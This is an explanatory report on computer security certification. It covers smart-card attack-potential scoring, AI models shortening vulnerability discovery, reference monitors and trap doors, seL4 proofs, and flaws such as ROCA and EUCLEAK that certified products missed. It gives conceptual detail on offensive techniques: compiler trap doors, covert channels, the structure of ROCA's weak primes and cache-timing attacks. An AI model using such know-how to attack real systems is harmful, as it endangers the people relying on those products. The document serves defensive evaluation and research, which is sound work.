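The main argument for the tables is that they make laboratories comparable. Two laboratories that disagree about a product can at least see whether they disagree about the time, the skill or the equipment. The smart-card industry has taken this furthest. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) was meant to give evaluators a common understanding. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, describe two further aids to consistency: catalogues of attack methods and a procedure for qualifying laboratories. ENISA's *EUCC, a candidate cybersecurity certification scheme* (2020) builds on this work for the European scheme by defining "technical domains", in which evaluators share an understanding of attacks on one kind of technology at AVA_VAN.4 and 5.

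ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the current European rules for cards. Unlike the CEM, it divides an attack into two phases. Identification means working out the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the first attacker's instructions. A card issuer needs to know how difficult each phase is, because once someone publishes a script for the attack online, only the difficulty of exploitation still protects the other cards. Evaluators score each phase and add the results. The points for elapsed time are as follows.

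| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months, only if analysis supports the estimate | 6 | 10 |

If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores zero, because the instructions would contain the key. Whether an attack is practical also depends on the rest of the system. An attack that takes a week is not practical if the operator deactivates a card's keys within days of its loss, but even an attack that takes a year may succeed if the card holds a key for the whole system.

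Smart card totals are not interchangeable with those in the CEM. According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a smart card resists a High attacker only if every attack on it scores at least 31, compared with 25 on the CEM's general scale.

The European rules also suggest that testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months. An evaluator is unlikely to spend longer than three months on attacks, so any score for a longer attack is a forecast from partial results. The vendor can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the vendor and evaluator cannot agree. This process is orderly, but the vendor has an interest in a higher score, and no real attacker takes part.

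The rules also allow the same attack on the same card to score lower in a later evaluation. When evaluators invent a new type of attack, the time and skill they spent inventing it count towards the score. After a date that the certification bodies agree on, those points no longer count, because later attackers can reuse the idea.

O'Donoghue leads a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices, and he thinks people use the smart-card method for products it was never meant for. The method concentrates on physical attacks on devices that often share keys and are hard to update. A phone usually has its own keys and gets regular patches, and its owner worries more about network attacks. Counting the samples an attacker destroys is of little use for phones, and the method hardly considers attacks that combine several weaknesses. His group is working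 on a way to rate software attacks.

Despite these objections, there is still a case for shared tables. It is strongest for products that resemble smart cards, because smart card evaluators have compared their findings on similar chips for many years. But laboratories that use the same table can agree and still be wrong about what an attack would require.

### AI tools and the cost of an attack

The CEM notes that tools can change a score, because expertise matters less once others have created and freely distributed attack tools that take little skill to use. AI models are becoming such tools, and they can also do the slow work of searching for flaws.

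Public evidence that AI can find software flaws on its own has grown quickly. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite without help. The Forum, an association of AI developers, sees the latest models' abilities as continuing this trend. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws on its own. Anthropic chose not to release that model to the public.

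ENISA (2026) concluded in July that the most advanced models shorten the path from discovering a flaw to exploiting it. It expected that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might reach a similar level within nine to twelve months. It also judged that skilled experts could get comparable results with existing models, so on its view expertise could still make up for a weaker model in mid-2026. TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier* goes further and argues that people no longer need deep technical skills to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. But it is a trade-press article about known flaws, and it offers little evidence about finding new ones in a chip whose design is secret.

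Nobody can convert this evidence directly into points, because evaluators have to estimate how long one attack on one product would take, and the evidence is a count of flaws across many programs. An invented example shows how much the score could change. Suppose the cheapest attack on a product takes one expert seven months, using public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. The attack scores 25, so the product passes AVA_VAN.5. If an AI model cut the work to a month, the time score would fall from 19 to 4.

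If only a few organisations can use the model, evaluators could reasonably count it as bespoke equipment, since the CEM's definition includes equipment with restricted distribution. That adds 7 points, for a total of 17, and the product fails AVA_VAN.4 as well as AVA_VAN.5. Once an equally good model is free to download and runs on ordinary hardware, the total falls to 10, and the product passes only AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. If ENISA's forecast is right, the fall to 10 could come within about a year of the fall to 17, well within the life of a five-year certificate.

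Defenders can use the same tools. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, has built and tested an AI system for penetration testing. If a laboratory finds more flaws before certification, the vendor can fix them, and the laboratory's scores should then be closer to the true difficulty of an attack. However, vendors of the most thoroughly examined products may have trouble keeping up. Qualcomm, a chip designer, complains in an abstract in ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026) that the security rules for development sites effectively prohibit cloud services and advanced AI tools for the most sensitive material. Those rules help vendors reach AVA_VAN.5 by keeping designs secret, but they also prevent engineers from using the tools to find flaws before attackers do. Laboratories have a different difficulty, because their evaluations must be reproducible. ICCC's *Real-World Applications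 of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), a talk from a German evaluation laboratory, covered where AI tools help despite this requirement and where they fall short.

Certification bodies have started to respond, so far mostly with discussion. At the Common Criteria conference in Rome in autumn 2026, the coordinator of the Italian certification body led a panel. According to ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, its subjects included how AI is changing the calculation of attack potential. The panel also covered the risk that evaluators will lose their skills. A panelist from the Italian cybersecurity agency argued in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) that certification should evolve rather than be replaced.

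Two of his colleagues warned in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* that when a vendor releases a patch, attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions within minutes and find new weaknesses. They also warned that vendors who develop with AI are making products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation.

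The written rules are changing more slowly. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new edition of the ISO version of the methodology, makes the annex on vulnerability assessment binding, whereas the 2022 CEM offers it as guidance. The main changes listed in its foreword concern terminology and the evaluators' tasks, not AI. O'Donoghue lists AI agents only as a "new topic" in rating the time a software attack takes. A separate ISO project is developing an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) describes it as a working draft in March. That table covers attacks on AI systems, so laboratories cannot use it to decide how many points to deduct when the attacker has an AI model.

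## What do the most demanding computer certifications require?

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share its large computers, and it needed to know whether the machines could keep secret files from users without clearance to see them. Test teams, then called tiger teams, logged in as ordinary users to find out. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, describes the tests he took part in as an Air Force officer, all of which found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

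Repairs made little difference. At the Pentagon, a team found that the GCOS operating system left a copy of users' passwords where anyone could print it. An intelligence organisation then worked hard to fix a very similar system, but a team got round the fixes and also broke into the computers networked to it. A third GCOS system had a contract that required security, but its flaws were so fundamental that the evaluators thought it could not be repaired. Multics, which its designers had meant to be secure from the start, was the best system the teams tested, but they broke into it too. Honeywell then built a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw they had reported, and they broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

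Schell concluded that finding holes and patching them would never produce a secure system. New testers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed. Most holes come from oversights in solving a hard design problem, and whoever writes the fix faces the same problem. Testing every possible program would show whether a system was secure, but it would take longer than the sun will last. He thought the Air Force was in one sense lucky to have such weak computers, because the greater danger would come when a team failed to break in and someone took that as evidence of security. Schell had an interest in the argument, since he was protesting against the end of a research programme he had worked on, but others had reached the same view before him.

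### Three properties of a reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. (This is James P. Anderson, a consultant, not the Anderson who compared how many bugs attackers and defenders find.) The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed to break into a system, and it would not have taken such a failure as evidence that the system was secure.

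The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. The Air Force had avoided this threat by clearing everyone who used a machine for the most secret file on it, which was expensive. The panel thought solving the problem might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40%.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each request for access against a table. The table shows which subjects (users and programs) may read, change or run which objects (files, devices and programs). The panel set three requirements for the monitor, and the failures of GCOS and Multics show why all three matter. Many of the details come from the 1974 evaluation of Multics, which Karger and Schell (2002) reprinted with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later*.

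The monitor must check every access. On the machine that ran GCOS, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read a file, and the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off. Multics did check requests, but a user could change a request after Multics approved it and before it carried it out. The programmers had taken this shortcut to make the system faster.

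The monitor must be protected from tampering. The team that broke into Multics added a few instructions to the operating system. Multics also kept a protected record of who had accessed what, and some people thought such a record was an adequate substitute for preventing access. The team edited the record to remove its own traces.

The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse completely. The whole GCOS operating system could not qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check. Keeping the monitor small is hard when it must also check everything, because each new kind of device or file gives it more to do.

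Even a perfect reference monitor would not make a system secure on its own. The panel assumed that the hardware works properly and that other measures would identify users correctly, guard the building and protect the communication lines. The assumption about hardware caused trouble decades later.

### Programs that turn against their users

Karger and Schell found particular flaws in Multics, but they thought their most important finding was that an attacker could plant malicious software. They put a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, into the master copy of Multics. It took up fewer than ten instructions out of about 100,000 and needed a password, so ordinary testing would not set it off. Honeywell then shipped it to customers, including the Pentagon. According to Schell, Honeywell could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked. It was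 found about a year after the report, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error message.

Customers who rebuilt the system from source code they had read could still end up with the trap door. The 1974 report pointed out that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could be corrupted to reinsert the trap door each time. A corrupt compiler could also recognise when it was compiling a new version of itself and copy the malicious code into it. Ken Thompson built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and made the attack famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

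A malicious program can leak secrets without breaking any access rules if someone who is allowed to read them runs it. Suppose an officer with access to secret files runs a tampered-with spreadsheet program. The program runs with her rights, so it can read whatever she can read, and if she may create a public file, it can copy a secret into one. A list of who may open which file does not prevent this, because the officer is on the list. The program is effectively an insider, even though the officer is loyal and has done nothing wrong.

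In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, addressed this with a mathematical model. Every file and every running program carries a label such as Secret or Unclassified. A program can't read anything above its own label or write to anything below it. The tampered spreadsheet can still read the secret file, but it can't copy the contents into an unclassified one, even if nobody has noticed that the spreadsheet is malicious.

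The spreadsheet might still leak information without writing to a file. It could fill the disk for a second to signal a one and leave it empty for a second to signal a zero, while an accomplice with no clearance watches how much space is free. Security engineers call this a covert channel. Such channels are slow, but they can still leak a short secret quickly. At one bit per second, a page of 3,000 characters takes almost seven hours to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes.

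### What class A1 added

The Orange Book reserved its highest class, A1, for systems that could meet this threat. A1 requires the same security functions as the class below it, B3, but much better evidence that they work. This demand for evidence makes A1 similar to EAL6 and EAL7 under the Common Criteria.

For A1, the developers start with a formal model of the security policy, such as Bell and LaPadula's, and prove that its rules are consistent. B2 and B3 also require a model. The A1 developers then write a formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what each function of the trusted part does, including the hardware functions it relies on. They must show that this specification conforms to the model, using formal proof as far as the tools available at the time allow.

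A1 requires only an informal argument for the last step, from specification to code. Developers match each part of the code to the part of the specification it implements, and reviewers check the match. A careful reviewer might well have caught the shortcut in Multics, which was a flaw in the implementation of a sound design, but A1 does not require a proof that would have ruled it out.

The developers must also use formal methods to look for covert channels, and estimate how fast each one could leak information. The Orange Book classes a channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast, and one below a single bit per second as acceptable in most settings. A channel that leaks an encryption key in four minutes might meet that standard, so an owner with short, valuable secrets should not rely on the general figure.

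Trusted distribution guards against tampering like the trap door that Honeywell unknowingly shipped, by requiring that the customer be able to confirm that the system it receives is exactly the one the evaluators examined. Karger and Schell explain that the compiler attack is also why developers of an A1 system must build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler.

Few systems ever reached A1. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first, in the mid-1980s. Karger and Schell also mention GEMSOS, a kernel for ordinary PC processors that was used in a system for managing encrypted network connections. Multics reached only B2, in 1985. An earlier project to rebuild it around a small kernel was going well when the Air Force stopped its computer security research in August 1976.

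Schell puts the remaining cost of the Air Force's programme at about $10 million over four years. The 1974 evaluation quotes an estimate that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Even if that estimate was several times too high, stopping the programme looks like a poor decision. One argument Schell heard was that nobody had caught an enemy agent breaking into a military computer. He replied that the Germans had trusted their Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War for much the same reason.

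### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, came close to selling an A1 system that could run ordinary software. Karger, one of its builders, described the work with his colleagues in a 1991 retrospective. They used a small kernel to divide one computer into several virtual machines, each running the operating system its users chose. Anderson's panel had suggested this approach as an alternative to a new secure operating system. On Digital's VAX computers, users could choose the company's own VMS or its version of Unix. Customers did not need to rewrite their programs, and an attacker who took over one of these operating systems would still be confined to its virtual machine.

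The project started in 1981. The VAX processor was not designed to be divided this way. Some of its instructions let a program see or change sensitive settings without alerting the kernel, so the team had to alter the processor's microcode, its lowest-level instructions. The finished kernel had just under 50,000 statements, arranged in layers so that people could study one layer at a time. It was fast enough for its developers to do much of their daily work on it.

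Some of its security measures limited ordinary functions. The code that controls disks and other devices had to be inside the kernel, so every new device meant more code to specify, review and search for covert channels. The first version didn't support Ethernet, a serious omission for a computer sold at the end of the 1980s. The team also found that two virtual machines could signal to each other by slowing down the hardware they shared, so it gave programs an inaccurate clock to make such signals harder to read.

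Digital cancelled the product in 1990, mainly because too few customers wanted to buy it. A few had tried it, but it had not yet received an A1 rating. Karger and Schell regard the kernel as a technical success because it combined an A1 design with good compatibility. They report that vendors say customers won't pay for high assurance, while customers say nobody has offered it to them in a mainstream product. Digital's experience supports the vendors, but only weakly, because customers could have rejected the product for its lack of Ethernet. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from the design, particularly about layering and keeping the kernel small. Lipner had sat on the 1972 panel.

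### Separation kernels

In 1981 John Rushby, a British computer scientist, proposed simplifying the kernel by leaving out rules about secret files and cleared users. His separation kernel divides a computer into partitions that behave like separate machines, and it allows messages between them only along routes that the owner has set in advance. If the owner connects only the encryption program to the network, data can leave only through that program. The encryption program must then enforce any rules about what may leave, so it needs its own assurance.

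The best-known certified example is INTEGRITY-178B, made by the American company Green Hills Software and used in military aircraft. The US scheme certified it at EAL6+ in 2008 against a protection profile for separation kernels. The evidence included a machine-checked proof that information in one partition could affect another only along permitted routes. The proof covered a handwritten model of the kernel that closely followed the C code, so the assurance still depended on the model matching the code.

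Unusually, the target of evaluation included the hardware, a particular circuit board with a PowerPC processor. This was honest, since a kernel depends on its processor, but a buyer with a different board could not simply rely on the certificate. The US scheme withdrew the protection profile in 2011, so no later product could earn the same certificate, which made a small market even less attractive.

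### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small kernel from an Australian research group, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues proved that its C code does what its specification requires. *PROMISE* (2026) describes this as the first machine-checked proof of its kind for a complete general-purpose kernel. The group used Isabelle, a proof assistant. People write the proof, and Isabelle accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

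The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, a small fraction of the size of Linux, and one person could read it in a few weeks. The proof took some 200,000 lines. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof work exposed more than a hundred bugs in the C code that testing had missed, most of them trivial slips.

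The proof compares the kernel's C code with a specification of what each operation should do. For example, deleting a program's right to use some memory should remove that right and change nothing else. The proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. The specification doesn't allow the kernel to crash or to run code that an attacker has slipped into its memory, so the kernel can never do either. Later proofs showed that programs can't change or read data without the necessary rights. Another check showed that, on some processors, the compiled machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. This closed the gap that A1 had left between specification and code.

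All of these results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved, and a false one can be serious.

| What the original proof assumed | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory behave as described | A program may read memory that the kernel never gave it |
| The assembly language and start-up code are correct | The kernel may start in a state that the proof does not cover |
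| Devices cannot write directly to protected memory | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
| The owner has given each program only the rights it should have | The kernel correctly enforces the wrong policy |

The 2009 proof also covered only a version of seL4 for one type of Arm processor with a single core. An owner who runs seL4 on another processor or on several cores needs a proof for that version. Without one, the owner has a carefully written but unproven kernel. These assumptions resemble those in a Common Criteria security target, but a proof has the advantage that the people writing it must find and write down most of them.

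### When the processor breaks an assumption

In January 2018 researchers published two families of attack, Meltdown and Spectre, that showed how the first assumption in the table could fail. To save time, a modern processor may fetch data before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to have it. If the program is not allowed, the processor throws the result away, but the data has already affected what is in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used memory. A program can work out what the data was by timing its own memory accesses. Engineers had assumed for decades that discarded results left nothing behind.

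Meltdown let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the operating system kernel's memory, even when the kernel's code was correct. The seL4 proof contained no mistake, but it was based on a model of a processor that hides the results of forbidden memory accesses, which the affected processors failed to do. The seL4 developers changed their version for Intel processors so that such an attack could reach much less of the kernel's memory.

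Researchers knew about timing leaks long before 2018. Wei-Ming Hu, who worked on the VAX kernel, described covert channels through shared caches in 1992, and the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential explicitly excludes timing. The surprises in 2018 were how much data an attacker could get and that no cooperating program had to send it. Since then, the seL4 group has worked on clearing the traces that one program leaves in the processor before another program runs. In 2019 it reported that common processors gave the kernel no reliable way to clear all of them, so a complete solution also needs chip makers to cooperate.

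I would be wrong to conclude from this that the proof was worthless.

### Proofs written by AI models

Few other systems have a proof like seL4's, mainly because it took 11 person-years. AI models are now good enough at writing proofs to change that, and a proof assistant makes it fairly safe to use them. The proof assistant Isabelle applies the idea of a security kernel to mathematics by having a small core check every step, so the rest of the program can't get a false step accepted. The core rejects a wrong proof whether an AI model or an engineer wrote it.

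Several groups have used seL4 as their test.

*PROMISE* tested an AI prover on 223 theorems from the seL4 project's proofs, including security proofs, and counted a proof as successful only if Isabelle could replay it. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a typical seL4 theorem to show why existing models struggled. The human proof has only three steps, but each combines a command with facts that the seL4 developers had already proved and named themselves. The training data of a model that learned mathematics from textbooks may not include these facts. The paper proposes training a model on such proofs, having it suggest one step at a time, and using a conventional program to repair mistakes that follow known patterns.

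*IsabeLLM* (2026) divides the work differently when proving statements about consensus, the methods by which many computers agree on a shared record. A general model, a variant of DeepSeek R1, drafts a whole proof of the statement. If a step fails, Sledgehammer, a search tool that comes with Isabelle, looks for a replacement. Any remaining errors go back to the model for another attempt.

The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much this could save. Besides the 11 person-years of proof, the kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and program, and its specification took about four months. If AI did all the proof work for nothing, about 2.5 of the 13.5 person-years would remain, so the cost would fall by roughly four-fifths. The real saving is likely to be smaller, because the 223 theorems came from a finished project in which people had already worked out what to prove and fixed the code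 until the theorems were true. In a new project, a failed proof may mean the model needs another attempt or the kernel has a bug, and someone has to find out which.

Even if proofs took less work, a person would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes a secure system, because Isabelle can confirm only that the code matches the specification. *FM-Agent* (2026) aims to apply Hoare-style reasoning to large systems, using a language model to work out what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. Large systems also have long specifications, and reading them could become most of the work.

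### How much of a useful system can be small

Schell argued that only the kernel has to be correct, because it will keep secret files from uncleared users even if all the other software is full of bugs, or even trap doors. This is attractive because the owner needs to prove only a few thousand lines of code and can run millions of lines of ordinary software on the same machine.

Some practical evidence supports this. In a DARPA project, Boeing put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system in one partition but could not reach the rest of the mission computer from there. As Schell said, a failed attack alone is weak evidence, but here the result agrees with a proof.

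Kernels tend to grow, however. The core of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people thought was very large. Karger and Schell cite a rough estimate that the US National Security Agency's security module for Linux, with its example policy, took up more than two and a half times as much, not counting Linux itself. Customer demand for networks, graphics and new devices puts pressure on developers to add trusted code. Digital resisted that pressure and ended up with a product too few people wanted.

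*The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013) disputes Schell's claim, at a conference that year, that the techniques of the 1980s had produced software without bugs. It argues that the software was just too hard to patch, so its owners protected it with guards, procedures and restricted connections. The criticism fits A1 systems well, since any change meant redoing much of the evidence. It is less convincing for seL4, whose developers have kept changing the kernel and its proof. AI tools that repair proofs should weaken the criticism further.

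Much of the damage in a useful system comes from actions the rules allow, and this is harder to prevent. A mail program has to read its user's letters and send messages to strangers. A malicious one can send the letters to a stranger, and the kernel won't block it because both actions are permitted. The designer can split the program in two, so that the part that reads letters can reach the network only through a small checker. The checker then has to distinguish letters the user meant to send from those she did not, and nobody has a short specification for that.

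## How have certified products fared against real attackers?

Once a certified product is on sale, outsiders can attack it for as long as they like, without following an evaluator's test plan. The flaws they find are the nearest thing to a check on whether products certified under the Common Criteria resist real attacks. Most of the known cases come from academics who broke a product in a laboratory, told the vendor and published, so they are not quite breach data.

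### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tried to count these flaws across the whole Common Criteria system. They took 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria Portal and looked for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. The catalogue has its own names for the products each flaw affects, and nobody had linked those names to certificates, so the group wrote a program to compare them with certificate titles. The program counts a pair as a match if the vendor is the same, the main version numbers agree and the wording is similar enough.

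The program found at least one recorded flaw for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, about 7% of the total. That 7% is not a failure rate, because the program could find flaws only for the 684 certificates (13%) that it matched to a catalogue name. Just over half of those 684 had a recorded flaw.

Matching by name also misses some flaws and wrongly counts others. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were right. The researchers had set a strict threshold to get that accuracy, so the program misses some genuine matches, and they did not measure how many. The program also treats the whole product as the target of evaluation, so it counts flaws in parts that no laboratory examined. It also doesn't show whether the vendor had already patched the certified build. Such patches probably explain some of the 41% of flaws that were public before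 the product got its certificate, which evaluators should have found in their search of public sources. They don't explain all of them, because one vendor did not fix three such flaws until three years after certification.

The biggest gap is in smart cards, where the program found only two distinct flaws, affecting 23 certificates. Card makers do not normally report flaws in this catalogue, so the low number is poor evidence that cards are secure, and the group left smart cards out of the rest of its analysis.

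The remaining products had much the same kinds of flaws as open-source software, most commonly buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it). This comparison covers only the types of flaws, so it does not show whether certified products have fewer of them.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products at higher levels had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no consistent trend.

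| Measure of the evaluation | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Grade of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Procedure for handling reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's level was therefore almost no help in predicting how many flaws it would have, though products at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. The group calls the correlations with severity strong, which somewhat overstates their size, but they are unlikely to be due to chance.

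Deeper evaluation may not have caused the difference. Companies that aim for a high level usually have small products with few functions, which would have had fewer serious flaws anyway. The standard severity score is also higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, so flaws in products that hardly use one tend to score lower. The score is only a rough guide to harm. ROCA, which disrupted the identity card systems of several countries, scores 5.9 out of 10.

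Uneven scrutiny and reporting may distort the figures even more. Researchers look for flaws in products that they can buy and that many people use, and some vendors publish their flaws more readily than others. In the last row of the table, vendors with stricter procedures for handling flaws had slightly more flaws on record, perhaps because they are better at reporting them. The group tested only for negative correlations, so it did not report this positive one as a finding.

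Leaving out smart cards also removed most of the products at the upper levels. In a later study the group found that cards made up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about EAL5 to EAL7, where buyers pay most for assurance. The study also did not adjust for differences in product size, number of users or number of researchers examining each product, as a fair comparison of evaluation levels would. Its data are equally compatible with deeper evaluation preventing some serious flaws and with it having no effect.

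### ROCA: a shortcut that passed evaluation

Individual cases show more about how a flaw gets through certification. The best documented is ROCA, a weakness in how chips from Infineon generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. Infineon is one of the largest makers of security chips.

An RSA key is secure only as long as nobody can work out two secret prime numbers from their product, which is public. A chip should therefore choose its primes at random from an enormous range. Finding primes this way is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software library used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime it produced had the form

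p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen primes, so only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long and M is 219 bits long, which leaves 37 bits for k, and a adds another 62. The chip therefore chose each prime from about 2⁹⁹ possibilities instead of 2²⁵⁶.

That is still far too many to try one by one, but mathematicians already knew how to reconstruct a prime from partial information, and the group found a way to reduce the number of guesses. For a 2048-bit key, the most common size in 2017, the attack took at most 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. An attacker could split the work among thousands of machines. *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification* (Matyáš, 2023) puts the average cost in 2017 at $20,000 of rented computing. The attacker needed only the public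 key, not physical access to the card.

Infineon's library was in devices with EAL5+ certificates. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's BSI had certified the library, including its shortcut for generating RSA keys, and nobody had found a mathematical weakness in the shortcut during certification. Matyáš, one of the flaw's discoverers, thinks the evaluation left out a step. It covered the random numbers that went in and the protection of the finished key, but apparently not how the chip turned those numbers into a key.

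Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library for certification as compiled files without source code. This is hard to reconcile with EAL5, which requires the vendor to supply the implementation of all security functions. The certification report they cite may describe what customers received rather than what the evaluators saw.

The researchers had no code of any kind. Starting in 2014, they generated and compared more than 60 million keys from 16 types of smart card and 22 software libraries. The Infineon keys stood out because dividing their primes by small numbers left an uneven spread of remainders. A laboratory with a sample card could have run the same comparison, but this was harder than it looks in hindsight. The researchers themselves published the odd statistics in 2016 before understanding how serious the anomaly was.

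Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy for part of the delay. Outside mathematicians could not check Infineon's unpublished method, and the scoring rules for attacks give a product extra points when its design is hard to obtain. Secrecy does stop some attackers, but in this case it also let a weak method spread for about five years before anyone noticed.

ROCA had a precedent in 2013, when Bernstein and colleagues factored 184 keys from government-issued smart cards. Both the manufacturer and the certification authority had advertised the cards as passing stringent certification. In this case the fault was in the random numbers themselves, which evaluators do examine.

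### A warning that did not arrive

The researchers told Infineon about ROCA in early February 2017, and Infineon says it immediately informed its customers. In June an affected Austrian health service sent an incident report to all EU member states, but the report named a company that had built the chip into its own product, not Infineon. Estonia, whose citizens use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote online, did not realise its cards were affected. The researchers contacted Estonia's computer emergency team themselves on 30 August, shortly before local elections.

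Estonia had about 800,000 vulnerable cards. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), both the vendors and the international warning systems had failed Estonia. The country recovered well because cardholders could update their cards online and switch to a second cryptographic method the cards already contained. The Authority describes impersonation of a cardholder as theoretically possible. It estimates that a billion or more chips were affected worldwide, while Nemec and colleagues had estimated at least tens of millions of devices.

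Certification records should have made it easier to find the affected products. In their first study, Janovsky and colleagues tried to trace the Estonian card from the Austrian report using only public certificates. The two products named in the report led to two chip certificates, which more than a hundred other certificates referred to. None of these covered the Estonian card, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. An expert could find the link by searching for the library's version number, but only after working out that the library was the problem.

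### A few chips under many cards

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues then mapped these dependencies for 5,394 certified products in *Chain of trust* (2024). Certificates often refer to other certificates, sometimes because one product contains another or replaces an older version. The researchers classified 400 of the 2,712 references by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, with an error rate of about 10%.

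About 62% of smart cards reused part of another certified product, compared with 3% of products that had nothing to do with cards. The component with the widest reach was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, on which 77 other products depended directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components lay beneath 23% of all smart cards with a valid certificate. (The paper's summary says that a dozen components support over 10% of all certified products, but its detailed figures are for cards.)

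The researchers then examined 15 groups of linked products to see how far a flaw might spread. In 69% of the references they checked, the product contained the whole component, so a serious flaw in the component would probably affect the product too. Buyers who get cards from two companies may think they have independent safeguards, but if both cards contain the same chip, they are exposed to a common-cause failure. Evaluating the shared chip thoroughly is efficient, and these chips usually have certificates at EAL5+ or higher, but any flaw the evaluation misses spreads to the products that contain the chip.

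The German and Dutch schemes try to limit this by requiring a certified product to be re-evaluated every 18 months when a new product relies on it. In the study, 1% of the Dutch products and 23% of the German ones broke this rule. The researchers could not explain the gap, though some re-evaluations may never have been published.

### What happens to the certificate

In November 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates on its citizens' identity cards. The chips inside the cards had separate Common Criteria certificates, which the certification bodies did not revoke when the flaw became public. A buyer who checked the official list could therefore still find a certificate for a product with a known flaw. Strictly, that certificate meant only that the product had passed an examination on a certain date, but few buyers would have read it that way.

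In later cases, certification bodies have withdrawn certificates, with mixed results. After researchers found a flaw in one family of products, a scheme archived four certificates, and vendors then reused the old evaluation results to get new certificates quickly. Janovsky and colleagues also found vendors who responded to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product, which can be reasonable for a card that nobody can update. Eurosmart (2022), an industry body, describes a similar procedure planned for the European scheme. The scheme would archive the old certificate and issue a new one with either a smaller scope or a grade that reflects the product's actual resistance. Eurosmart saw shortcomings in this approach for identity documents that people were already carrying.

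Certified products are sometimes repaired and recertified after a flaw is found, which is the better outcome. In 2024, Thomas Roche discovered EUCLEAK, a flaw in an Infineon library that let an attacker with physical access to a device recover its secret signing key. He counted about 80 evaluations at the highest levels that had missed the flaw over 14 years. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with BSI certificates apparently had the flaw and needed recertification with updated software.

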